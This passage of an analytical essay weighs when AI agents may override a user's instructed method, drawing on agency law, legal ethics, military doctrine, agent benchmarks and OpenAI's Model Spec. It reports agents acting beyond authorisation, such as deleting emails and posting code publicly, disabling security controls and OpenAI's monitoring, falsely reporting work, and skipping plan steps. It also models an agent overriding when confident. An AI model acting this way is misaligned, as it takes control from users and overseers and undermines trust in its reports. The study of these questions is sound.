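In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to comply with "all lawful instructions" about what they do for the principal, with no exception for instructions the agent considers inefficient. Another section requires agents to act loyally for the principal's benefit, but that duty doesn't replace the duty to obey.

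An agent still has to work out what an instruction means. Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), authorizes agents to do what the principal has stated or implied, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account. An agent hired to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase agreement, but not one that waives the principal's right to sue the seller over childhood bullying.

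Section 2.02 differs from the inferred-goal view because it also ranks the evidence of what the principal meant. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. The agent may ask how a reasonable person in its position would read the words in context only if it doesn't know. A human agent who knows that the manager wants batches can't read her request as one for speed, even if the context strongly suggests that managers like speed. But an agent who finds that the import tool accepts only 150 records may use smaller batches, because nothing she said settles that problem and her objective does.

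The Restatement also lets agents refuse unlawful instructions and resign by notifying the principal. Their authority ends automatically when circumstances change so much that they should conclude the principal would no longer agree to the action. If the import tool began to corrupt records after the seventh batch, for example, the agent should stop using it. But losing authority to use one method doesn't give the agent authority to use another. Unless the manager's earlier instructions cover the direct copy, the agent has to ask her before using it.

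### What a client can insist on

Lawyers have more freedom over means. Model Rule 1.2(a), set out in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about objectives but only to consult the client about means. The client also decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to have a jury and whether to testify. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), defence lawyers can choose jurors, witnesses, motions and objections without the client's advance knowledge or consent.

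According to the official comments in the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, clients tend to defer to lawyers about means on technical, legal and tactical questions, while lawyers tend to defer to clients on expense and "concern for third persons who might be adversely affected". Under that division, the manager would probably still get to choose the batches even if the agent had a lawyer's freedom, because she is spending two days to protect patients.

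If lawyer and client still disagree about means, the rule deliberately leaves open whose choice prevails. They have to look for a solution both can accept. If they can't find one, the lawyer may withdraw if the disagreement is fundamental, and the client may dismiss the lawyer. The rule therefore leaves the lawyer some room to act against the client's instructions, but only after consulting the client.

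The Supreme Court considered the limits of a client's control over means in *Jones v. Barnes* (1983). David Barnes, convicted of robbery, wanted his court-appointed lawyer to raise several points on appeal. The lawyer rejected most of them, sent Barnes a list of seven he was considering, invited comments, and argued three. The court held that Barnes had no constitutional right to make the lawyer argue the points he asked for, even if they weren't frivolous. Its main reason was that weak arguments distract judges from strong ones, so following Barnes's method would have put his own goal at risk.

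Justice Brennan dissented. He accepted the advice to choose a few good arguments as sound, but wrote that the Constitution "does not require clients to be wise". A defendant may want to press an argument for political reasons or to protect someone else. Brennan also thought that appeals differ from trials, where lawyers make hundreds of decisions in minutes or seconds and can't consult the client on each. An AI agent faces both kinds of decision. It can't ask the manager about every database query, but it has plenty of time to ask about replacing a two-day import.

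The ruling sets only a constitutional minimum. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but thought that a lawyer is ethically obliged to advise the client as well as possible and then argue any nonfrivolous point the client insists on. The American Bar Association's standards for criminal appeals took the same position at the time. This resembles the control view's rule of objecting and then complying.

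In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that a lawyer could not concede his client's guilt over the client's objection. Robert McCoy faced the death penalty for killing members of his estranged wife's family. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was guilty, hoping to save his life. *Supreme Court says lawyer cannot override client's wish to maintain innocence* (Sherman, 2018) reported that McCoy had objected repeatedly and that the vote was six to three in his favor. The court accepted that conceding guilt might be the best way to avoid execution, but McCoy's objective was to maintain his innocence, and the choice of objective was his.

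According to a summary on publicdefenders.us, the court classed the lawyer's error as structural, so McCoy didn't have to show that it had changed the outcome. On the decision whether to concede guilt, American law accepts the control view's claim that an override can wrong someone even if it does them no harm. The court distinguished *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), in which it had allowed a similar concession because the defendant stayed silent when his lawyer proposed it. McCoy, by contrast, had told his lawyer that he objected.

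It's hard to draw a general test from these two cases. Conceding guilt looks like a tactic until the client says he would rather risk death than do it. Barnes could have said that having certain arguments heard was his objective, yet the court still left the choice of arguments to his lawyer. The D.C. Bar acknowledges in its comments that a clear distinction between objectives and means "sometimes cannot be drawn". The courts use a short list of decisions that always belong to the client. A developer could do the same, but a clinic would need a different list from a murder trial.

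### Mission command

Armies that practise *mission command* go further than lawyers in leaving methods to the delegate. A commander states the operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about, together called the commander's intent, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The idea owes much to the Prussian and German practice of *Auftragstaktik*. Subordinates choose the method because the officer on the spot can see things the commander can't, radios fail, and a detailed plan may be out of date within the hour.

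Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge so that the rest of the battalion can cross a river by dawn. It finds the bridge destroyed, but there is a ford two kilometres upstream. The captain should secure the ford, because the commander's intent was to get the battalion across. Holding the ruined bridge until new orders came would follow the instruction but not serve that intent. The captain should also report the change if the radio works.

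This is the best human precedent for the inferred-goal view, but it applies mainly to methods the commander left open or events made useless. Orders under mission command still contain binding instructions about method, such as boundaries a unit may not cross without coordination, because a neighbouring unit may be firing there. A captain who sees a quicker route through the neighbour's sector can't take it just because it serves the commander's intent. The manager's batches are more like such a boundary than like the ruined bridge, because they still work and exist to prevent harm the agent may not foresee.

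### Why people accept a delegate's choice of method

Sculptors, lawyers and officers all choose methods that their principals might not have chosen, but few people think they are usurping control. Several features of these relationships help explain why.

| | Contractor | Defence lawyer | Subordinate officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance | The client commissions a result and leaves the method open | The client can authorise particular steps and later withdraw permission | The commander decides how much of the method to leave open |
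| Shared training | Skill in the craft, which the client can judge from past work | Law school, a licence and professional rules | Common doctrine and joint exercises |
| Liability | Usually answers for their own negligence | Risks malpractice claims and professional discipline | Answers to the commander, who answers for the whole unit |
| Dismissal | The client can end the job, though perhaps at a price | A paying client can change lawyers | The commander can relieve the officer |
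| Scale | One commission | One lawyer's caseload | One unit |

An AI assistant can meet the condition of consent fairly easily. The manager could tell her agent to choose the method for all routine migrations, and she could withdraw that permission. Under the Restatement's rule on consent to otherwise disloyal conduct, the agent must disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgement, and the consent must cover a specific act or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. The rule doesn't cover disobedience, but if the same standard applied, a line in the terms of service that lets an agent "optimise workflows" would hardly count as consent to drop the batch checks.

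Consent also means less when people can't choose their delegate. Brennan pointed out that paying clients can say from the start how much control they want and avoid lawyers who won't accept direction, but the state had assigned Barnes his lawyer. Employees whose company has picked their AI assistant are in a similar position, as are customers if every assistant on the market overrides instructions in the same way.

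Shared training is harder to reproduce, because an AI agent doesn't pick up an organisation's unwritten expectations as a new employee would. Baum and colleagues add that a conversation can correct a human subordinate who has misread a manager's priorities, but is not guaranteed to change an AI agent's underlying dispositions. An agent that has learned a great deal about databases may still not know why this clinic distrusts bulk copying. Written procedures and a record of past corrections would help, as would the military practice of the backbrief, in which subordinates explain their plan to the commander before they carry it out. An agent could do this in a minute. Explaining a plan well doesn't prove that the agent will follow it, but the manager would at least find out about the direct copy while she could still refuse.

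The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so an AI assistant has no duty under section 8.09. It also can't pay damages or lose a licence, so its developer, the clinic or the manager has to answer for what it does. Baum and colleagues propose that whoever sets an agent's rules should be morally answerable for its conduct regardless of fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. That is reasonable if the agent keeps to the precautions. The manager took one when she asked for batches, and an agent that overrides her removes the basis for holding her answerable. Baum and colleagues assign responsibility differently for failures to specify the right rules and failures to comply with them. An override would be a failure to comply, which suggests that responsibility lies with whoever built or supplied the agent rather than with the manager.

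A manager can easily cut off an AI agent's access, and she owes it no notice period, but firing it may not protect her choice of method. Under the Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority whatever the two have agreed, but the revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice of it. A fast agent may finish the copy before her message arrives. She also needs to know that the agent has departed from her method. Barnes knew which arguments his lawyer had rejected because the lawyer wrote to him, but a principal who isn't told about a change has no reason to dismiss anyone. Even if she does replace the agent, a new one running on the same model may do the same thing.

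AI assistants differ from human delegates most in scale. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a *span of control* from the study of organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. If each of a manager's five employees departs from her instructions once a week and tells her so, she has about one departure to consider each working day. If she has 100 agents that each do ten tasks a day and depart from her method in 3% of them, she has 30 a day. Even if every agent reports honestly, she will probably stop reading the reports, and she can't dismiss an agent over a decision she never read about. Tomašev and colleagues accept looser oversight for routine work but want the delegator to keep more authority over irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database. A manager with 100 agents could let most of them choose their own methods and save her attention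 for the few jobs where she has asked for a particular one.

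## How current agents treat instructed methods

An agent told to import records in batches might instead copy them directly because it judges that method better. It might also do so because it lost track of the instruction during a long job, misread it, or couldn't get the import tool working. The manager loses her checks in every case, but the causes need different remedies. Forgetting, misreading and inability are *lapses*, which should become rarer as models improve. In a *deliberate override*, the agent understands the instruction and could follow it but chooses not to. On the control view, deliberate overrides will become more common as assistants become more capable.

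A single compliance rate can hide a rise in deliberate overrides. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a weak agent departs from the requested method by mistake in 30 and on purpose in 2, while a stronger agent does so by mistake in 10 and on purpose in 8. Compliance would rise from 68% to 82%, even though deliberate overrides had quadrupled.

Researchers have several ways to tell whether an agent departed from an instructed method because it disagreed or because it forgot or couldn't follow it. A reminder should fix forgetting but not disagreement. If the agent follows the same instruction in other circumstances, inability is an unlikely explanation. A lapse also shouldn't depend on how attractive the alternative is. Researchers can also read the agent's reasoning or ask for its opinion, as Yang did with the models that advised a simulated executive. Most studies of instructed methods use none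 of these techniques systematically, though some contain enough detail to rule out an explanation.

### Coding agents and their plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. Its standard instructions tell the agent to find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that triggers the bug (reproduction), edit the code (patch), and test the edit (validation), but nothing forces the agent to follow this four-phase plan.

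The study used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, none of which was among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model worked under eight settings:

- the standard plan
- no plan
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with extra runs of the project's existing tests
- the plan with a closing summary of the changes
- the plan with the patch moved ahead of reproduction
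- the standard plan, repeated to the agent every five steps

Liu and colleagues score each run on three measures. *Coverage* is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once. *Order* is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences come in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. *Fidelity* falls below one if the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. The overall score is

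compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent read files for three steps, edited the code at the fourth, and submitted a patch that didn't fix the bug. It had skipped reproduction and validation, so its coverage and order were both 2/4. It did nothing outside the plan, so its fidelity was 1. Its compliance was therefore (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

The measure works better for bug fixing than it would for the clinic, because it counts a phase as covered once it has happened and uses only the first occurrence to judge order. An agent that stopped for the manager's approval after the first batch and then ran the other 19 without pausing would get a perfect score of 1.

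Compliance varied a lot between models. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but often added steps, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but often skipped phases or did them out of order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

GPT-5 mini's behaviour is difficult to explain as a lapse. It could write reproduction tests, since it did so for hard bugs, and repeating the plan every five steps barely changed its compliance. Liu and colleagues conclude that it adapts its strategy to the difficulty of the problem. This may be the study's clearest sign of an agent deliberately overriding an instruction, but they classified the agents' actions rather than their reasoning. GPT-5 mini may have learned in training that easy bugs don't need a reproduction test,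 and followed that habit without weighing it against the instruction.

The reordered plan gives similar evidence about Devstral-small. Liu and colleagues told the agents to patch the code before writing the reproduction test. In the runs where Devstral-small fixed the bug, its order score averaged 0.75, exactly what an agent gets under the new plan for keeping the old sequence. Liu and colleagues say that agents "override" a poor order in favour of one that better supports their problem-solving. The old order is sensible, because a test written first confirms that the bug exists. But an agent repeating a memorised routine would get the same score, and Liu and colleagues suspect elsewhere in the paper that models have overfitted to the standard plan.

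DeepSeek-V3 was the only model whose compliance clearly rose with reminders, which suggests that it had omitted some steps because it forgot them. All four models fixed more bugs with reminders, including those whose compliance hardly changed. Repeating the plan seems to have helped them return to the task after they had turned to unrelated files.

### When the plan helps and when it hurts

All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, even though it had followed the plan least closely. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. GPT-5 mini tended to follow it slightly less closely in successful runs, as one would expect of a model that follows the plan mainly when a bug is hard.

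A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. When Liu and colleagues removed only the reproduction phase from the plan, success fell notably for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which used that phase even without a plan. Both models reproduced bugs less consistently under the shortened plan than with no plan, which shows that they skipped a useful step more often because the plan left it out. In this case, less deference, or at least an objection, would have served the principal better.

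DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. With reproduction removed, it wrote malformed commands in 349 runs, many of which ended early. These errors don't show whether the model preferred another method, because they came from failing to use the software correctly.

The standard plan could also prevent a model from fixing a bug. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one, though only four to 16 of these per model remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for random variation between runs. In those cases, the model had followed the instruction to write a reproduction test, written a faulty one, and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without that instruction, it wrote a correct patch directly. Supporters of the inferred-goal view can cite these bugs as cases where an agent should have skipped the step. However, Liu and colleagues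 warn that the models may have seen the solutions in training, which would make skipping the test look wiser than it was.

To check whether familiarity with the problems had affected the results, the researchers repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set designed to overlap less with training data. The models solved so few of its problems that the comparison uses only 31 that at least one of them had solved. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort alternating between reading and editing code and didn't reach validation. An agent that runs out of steps before it can test anything hasn't overridden the instruction to test. More capable models would probably have got further through the plan.

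### Instructions that fade over a long job

Liu and colleagues gave their agents one plan for one bug. On larger projects, people add instructions as they go and change their minds about earlier ones. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 such projects. Each project had about seven turns, each with a new user request, and about 91 constraints in total. Some constraints govern the product, such as the language of code comments, and others govern the method, including which tools to use, the order of steps, and whether to back up a file before changing it.

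The table gives the percentage of constraints that five of the 11 models satisfied, early and late in a project.

| Model | Turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 | 67.7 | 58.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 57.7 | 50.5 |

Only the longer projects reached a ninth turn, so part of the decline may come from differences between projects. But compliance fell for every model, and generally fell less for the strongest ones.

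Even GLM-5.2, the best of them, satisfied every constraint in only 12.7% of turns. This rate is low partly because an average turn has 13 constraints. An agent with an independent 80% chance of satisfying each one would satisfy all 13 only about 5% of the time. Still, a person who gives 13 instructions should expect the agent to break two or three.

Many of these failures look like lapses. The agents almost always put files in the right place and used the right text encoding, but they did badly on exact quantities, such as a required number of lines. An agent has no obvious reason to prefer 45 lines to the 40 someone asked for. They also did badly on constraints on how to order and coordinate several steps, where a deliberate preference for another order is more plausible. Wen and colleagues attribute these failures to difficulty keeping track of a long project, but they didn't test whether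 the agents disagreed with the instructions.

Agents' compliance declined less for constraints in a project's policy file, which sets project-wide rules, than for constraints users gave in conversation. This is consistent with forgetting being the main problem, since deliberate rule-breaking would be no less likely for rules in a file. The agents also followed changes to existing constraints less reliably than new constraints, probably because the old version interfered. This matters for control over means, which includes the power to change a method later. On this evidence, a manager who reduced the batch size from 200 to 100 halfway through a job would be less likely to get batches of 100 than if she had first specified a batch size at that point.

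### "Use pnpm, not npm"

Many software projects now keep their standing instructions to agents in a file, often named AGENTS.md. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, calls rules about commands and tools "process constraints" and gives "Use pnpm, not npm" as an example. Both programs install JavaScript packages. An agent that uses the wrong one may well finish its task, so a test of the result could miss the violation.

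Sharma distinguishes two reasons why an agent breaks a clear rule. In an *omission*, the agent doesn't attend to the rule while it works. In an *override*, it puts common patterns in the surrounding code, or finishing the task quickly, ahead of the project's guidance. This is close to the distinction between lapse and deliberate override, although an agent can copy a common pattern without deciding to disobey. Sharma counts the effects of the two causes together.

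Sharma tested turning written rules into automatic checks. When an agent types a command that begins with "npm", a small program intercepts it and looks up the rules. If the command breaks one, the program blocks it and shows the agent which rule it broke. Other checks examine the code the agent has written. The agent then has up to five rounds to correct itself.

Sharma used GPT-5.2 on 300 bug-fixing tasks. With the instruction file alone, 67.0% of its final patches had no violations that the automatic checks could detect. With the checks, the figure rose to 88.3%, and the remaining violations all concerned the code itself rather than commands or project structure. When a second language model reviewed the work and gave feedback in place of the checks, the figure was 50.3%.

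The comparison is biased towards the automatic checks, because the same checks that corrected the agent also graded it. The checks were also sometimes wrong, and human reviewers agreed with about 83% of a sample of violations flagged in existing code. The system also interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks two other package managers that the rule's author may not have had in mind.

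The improvement shows that GPT-5.2 was usually able to follow the rules it had broken. It can't show why the model broke them, because an agent that has forgotten a rule and one that prefers npm will both switch to pnpm when npm stops working. GPT-5.2 fixed 57.3% of the bugs with the automatic checks and 53.0% with the instruction file alone, a statistically significant difference. Deference to the project's methods therefore didn't make the agent less useful, at least where the rules came from the documentation and settings of established projects.

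### Overstepping when the task is short

Forgetting is a less likely explanation when a job takes only a few minutes. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 short tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. She loses nothing important, but she had asked for suggestions so that she could decide.

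The study covered 6,864 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and program. These models are newer than those in the studies of plans and coding constraints.

Inability can't explain much of this, because every task had a permitted route to completion and three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks. Rescuing failing tasks wasn't the main reason either, since 19.1% of the completed runs also went beyond what the user had authorised. The remaining explanations are misreading and deliberate override. Misreading is a serious possibility because users give permission in ordinary language and leave much implied. In another task, the user tells an agent to diagnose a programming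 error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code in a forum reply under the user's name without being told to post.

Comparing harmful and harmless overstepping partly tests whether agents overstep because they don't notice the limits. Zhang and colleagues wrote 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would cause a direct safety or privacy harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 24.4% of the harmless ones. Failure to notice a limit shouldn't depend on whether crossing it would cause harm, so the potential for harm seems to affect some of this model's behaviour. The other three models showed no significant difference. Either they didn't notice the limits, or the prospect of harm made little difference to whether they kept to them.

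Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the agent program, reasoning effort and the subject of the task. But they didn't assign agents to ask or not to ask, so agents may have asked more often when they would have been careful anyway. The simulated user also refused any proposal that went too far, which turned an implied limit into an explicit one.

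An agent can overstep a limit without replacing a method. If it suggests how to tidy an inbox and then tidies it without being asked, it has used the method its user wanted but gone further. In both kinds of case, the agent makes a decision the user had kept, and it can do both at once when an instruction is itself a limit, such as a rule to wait for approval. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that agents in two cases took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it.

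### What users notice

Benchmarks count violations that researchers have defined in advance, while reports from users show which ones people object to. Mittal and colleagues sorted the failures in their 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 kinds. Besides the 13.0% in which an agent ignored an explicit instruction, there were 7.5% in which it did work outside the scope of the task, such as changing files the user hadn't mentioned. In another 1.3%, the agent bypassed or disabled a security control to get on with its work. In 10.3%, it gave a false account of what it had done, for instance by reporting a change it never made.

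Mittal and colleagues excluded cases where an agent couldn't solve the problem, which removes one kind of inability. They kept cases where an agent ignored an instruction, whatever the cause. A user who sees that an agent used the wrong tool usually can't tell whether it forgot the instruction.

They also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Respondents expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). The failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included bypassed security controls, consequential actions taken without asking, and false reports of work done. If their expectations are right, users will tend to catch the failures that matter least to them, which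 is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users to spot overrides and object.

The finding rests on 14 to 17 ratings for each kind of failure, and only about half came from people who had experienced that failure. These people rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They may have learned to cope with it, but their group also leaves out anyone who experienced the failure without noticing it.

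Some participants had changed how they work as a result. One had started reviewing every code change before accepting it, instead of trusting the agent's summary. This protects against silent substitution when the work leaves a readable record, but the user has to do it every time.

### Regret without a bad result

A person can object to what an agent did even when the result is fine. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. The study calls it "delegation regret" when someone rates the output as successful but is unhappy with how the agent acted.

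The strongest reaction came from a task in which the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. Students rated its success at 3.70 and their wish that the agent had asked first at 4.65, far higher than for any other task. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without asking. The wish to be asked was only 2.40 for a task with higher stakes, checking which version of an assignment to submit, where the agent only gave advice that the student could ignore. The comparison suggests that people care most about approving actions that reach someone else and can't be undone, although the two tasks differed in other ways.

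The email task is weaker evidence against override than it first appears, because the students had asked OpenClaw to send the email. One of them acknowledged this but still thought it should have let a person review the email first. The students regretted the lack of a review that nobody had requested. The task also had the lowest success rating of the five, 3.70, so some of their unhappiness may have been about the email itself.

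The schedule task is closer to a real case of overstepping. Students asked for a two-day plan, and eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had also written a file to their folder. They rated the schedule highly, at 4.30. One complained that OpenClaw had "failed to mention" the extra file, which suggests that telling students about it would have removed at least part of the objection.

People seldom mention the checks they later miss when they describe what they want from an AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of an AI agent, from booking travel to managing symptoms. Each person considered nine of these uses, and those open to some automation described how they would like the AI to do the task. People asked for help or collaboration in about 66% of the descriptions and asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished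 work in 48%, with many asking for both. They explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8% of the descriptions.

The two studies asked different people different questions, so the gap between 8.8% and the students' unanimous complaint is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the idea that people assume they will get to approve important steps, and say so only after an agent hasn't let them. That would be a problem for both positions, because an agent that defers only to stated methods would miss most of these wishes, and one that infers what people want would have to infer that they want to be asked.

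People were also more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. They wanted less automation where they worried that it would make their lives less fulfilling. That worry gives some support to the intrinsic version of the control view, because it is about the value of doing something oneself rather than the quality of the result. But as with the research on job design, it may not extend to choosing a method for someone else to use.

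### Whether override rises with capability

None of these studies shows that more capable models deliberately override instructed methods more often, and the trends they do show are mostly towards better compliance. The stronger models in Wen and colleagues' tests satisfied more constraints, and their compliance declined less over a long project. Among complaints about agents on Reddit, the share about ignored instructions or departures from plans fell from 31.4% in January 2025 to 20.7% in June 2026. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that people now give them larger tasks. The share may also have fallen because other complaints increased, particularly about agents that keep running without making progress.

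Zhang and colleagues found that, across 24 combinations of model, effort and program, agents that completed more tasks were neither more nor less likely to overstep. The rate of overstepping was also nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). However, three of the four models completed nearly the same share of tasks, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of capability. *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests whether assistants ask clarifying questions and leave important decisions to the user, found in 2025 that support for human agency didn't consistently increase with capability. Scores varied substantially between developers, which suggests that training is an important influence.

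Agents could comply more often overall while deliberately overriding instructed methods more often, if lapses fell by more than overrides rose. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs, which may be an example of deliberate override, but four models from three developers are too few to show whether it did this because it was more capable.

Yang's experiments separate preference from compliance more directly because they recorded both the models' opinions and their actions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had their own views about equally often but acted on them very differently, so capability alone is unlikely to determine how often an agent overrides people.

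A direct test would give successive models from one developer the same tasks, each with a requested method and a faster alternative. Researchers would vary how much time the alternative saved. They would ask the agent to restate the instruction just before the relevant step, to rule out forgetting and misreading, and rerun the task without the alternative, to confirm that the agent could use the requested method. If newer models abandoned the requested method more often, and did so more as the time saved grew, that would be good evidence for the control view's prediction. The prediction would be wrong for models trained in that way if they kept to the requested method however much time the alternative saved.

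## Rules for when an assistant may depart from a requested method

An agent at the clinic that prefers a direct copy can comply with the manager's request for batches, ask her to change it, or override her. Which of these does best on average depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that she would welcome the change
- g, what she gains from the change if she welcomes it
- L, what she loses from it if she doesn't
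- c, the cost of asking her, including the interruption and any wait

Complying leaves everything as she arranged it, so it can serve as the zero point. Relative to complying, the other two are worth

override = pg − (1 − p)L

ask = pg − c

If the agent asks, she accepts a change that is good for her and refuses one that isn't, so she gets the whole gain, g, and avoids the loss, L. In the earlier clinic examples, g was 3 and L was 5. Suppose being asked leaves her 0.2 worse off, whether she accepts or refuses.

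| p | Override | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −4.60 | −0.05 | Comply |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | 1.30 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.50 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 2.92 | 2.77 | Override |

Asking is best when p is between c/g, about 0.07, and 1 − c/L, which is 0.96. Above 0.96, the expected loss from a wrong override is smaller than the loss from asking, so an agent guided by expected value alone stops asking. The size of the gain doesn't affect this upper limit, because the agent can get the gain whether it asks or overrides. A larger possible loss raises the limit. If an unwelcome copy would lose her 50 points instead of 5, the agent should keep asking until it is 99.6% sure.

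To protect her control over the method, developers therefore need either to set a rule or to make the agent value her control separately. A rule could forbid overrides and leave the agent to choose between complying and asking. At p = 0.99 she loses 0.15 points under this rule, and she never loses more than c, the loss from being asked a question. The rule also protects her from an overconfident agent. If the agent believes p is 0.99 when it is really 0.9, overriding leaves her 0.3 points worse off than asking. She is better off under the rule if more than a third of the agent's 99% judgements are overconfident by this much.

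Alternatively, developers could subtract a penalty v for every override. The agent then prefers asking to overriding whenever v + (1 − p)L exceeds c, so a penalty slightly above 0.2 is enough at any level of confidence. A large gain can't outweigh this penalty the way it could outweigh the earlier bonus for obedience, because the agent can get the same gain by asking. The penalty stops working when asking becomes too difficult, for instance because the manager is asleep.

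All of this assumes she answers correctly. If she wrongly refuses one good change in ten, the agent switches from asking to overriding at about p = 0.91 instead of 0.96, and a large gain again favours overriding. If she approves everything without reading it, asking has the same result as overriding, minus the 0.2 lost by asking. An agent that knew this and cared only about results would stop asking her.

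### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's own "root" rules come first, followed by system messages, instructions from developers who build products on the model, and instructions from users. A user's instruction applies unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, a later one replaces it, or the assistant suspects it is a mistake.

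An agent might use the exception for mistakes to disregard the batches, reasoning that nobody would choose a two-day import on purpose. OpenAI mostly closes this loophole with a root rule about the letter and spirit of instructions. When an instruction seems at odds with what the user wants, or looks like a slip such as a missing "not", the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything potentially costly.

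Under the same rule, the assistant should consider people's unstated goals, as it would under the inferred-goal view. It can use them to interpret a request and to give advice, but it mustn't pursue them in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. In OpenAI's example, a user is having a difficult time with a peer. The assistant can suggest what to say, but under no circumstances should it message the peer itself. OpenAI says the assistant, like a conscientious employee, may push back but should then respect the user's final decision.

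For longer tasks, OpenAI adds a stricter rule. The assistant and the user agree on a scope of autonomy, which sets the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and the points at which it must stop for approval. The assistant keeps to that scope until the user or developer approves a change, and "no exceptions apply", even when leaving it seems best for the user. If a broader scope would produce much better results, the assistant should tell the user and request it.

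If the clinic's agreed scope included the batches, the agent would have to propose the direct copy and wait, whether p was 0.6 or 0.999. The rule is therefore a constraint, but it covers only what is in the scope. A manager who mentions the batches in passing to an agent with a loosely defined job has to rely on the more flexible rule about letter and spirit.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models taking more consequential actions have to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarised this as grasping what people actually want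 instead of following instructions word for word.

That summary alone could describe the inferred-goal view, but the revised Spec also contains a warning against acting on such inferences. In the passage, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI accepts that a model which follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate. But it says a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement for theirs. The model may predict that someone will regret sending an angry email, and may raise the point, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

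Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the manager would choose the direct copy if she knew about it. Under this passage, its confidence is a reason to tell her about the copy but doesn't count as her consent. The passage separates estimating what she wants from acting on that estimate, which the assistance-game calculations combine.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a related rule in the revision, under which preferences that a model infers from context may never outweigh explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. If the agent infers from the manager's emails that she is impatient, her request for batches still takes precedence. In the earlier calculations, a strong enough prior belief could override that request. However, the rule does not protect her request from those with more authority, such as a vendor that built the agent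 for fast migrations. Under the 2025 version, even the implied intent behind a developer's instruction could override a user's request.

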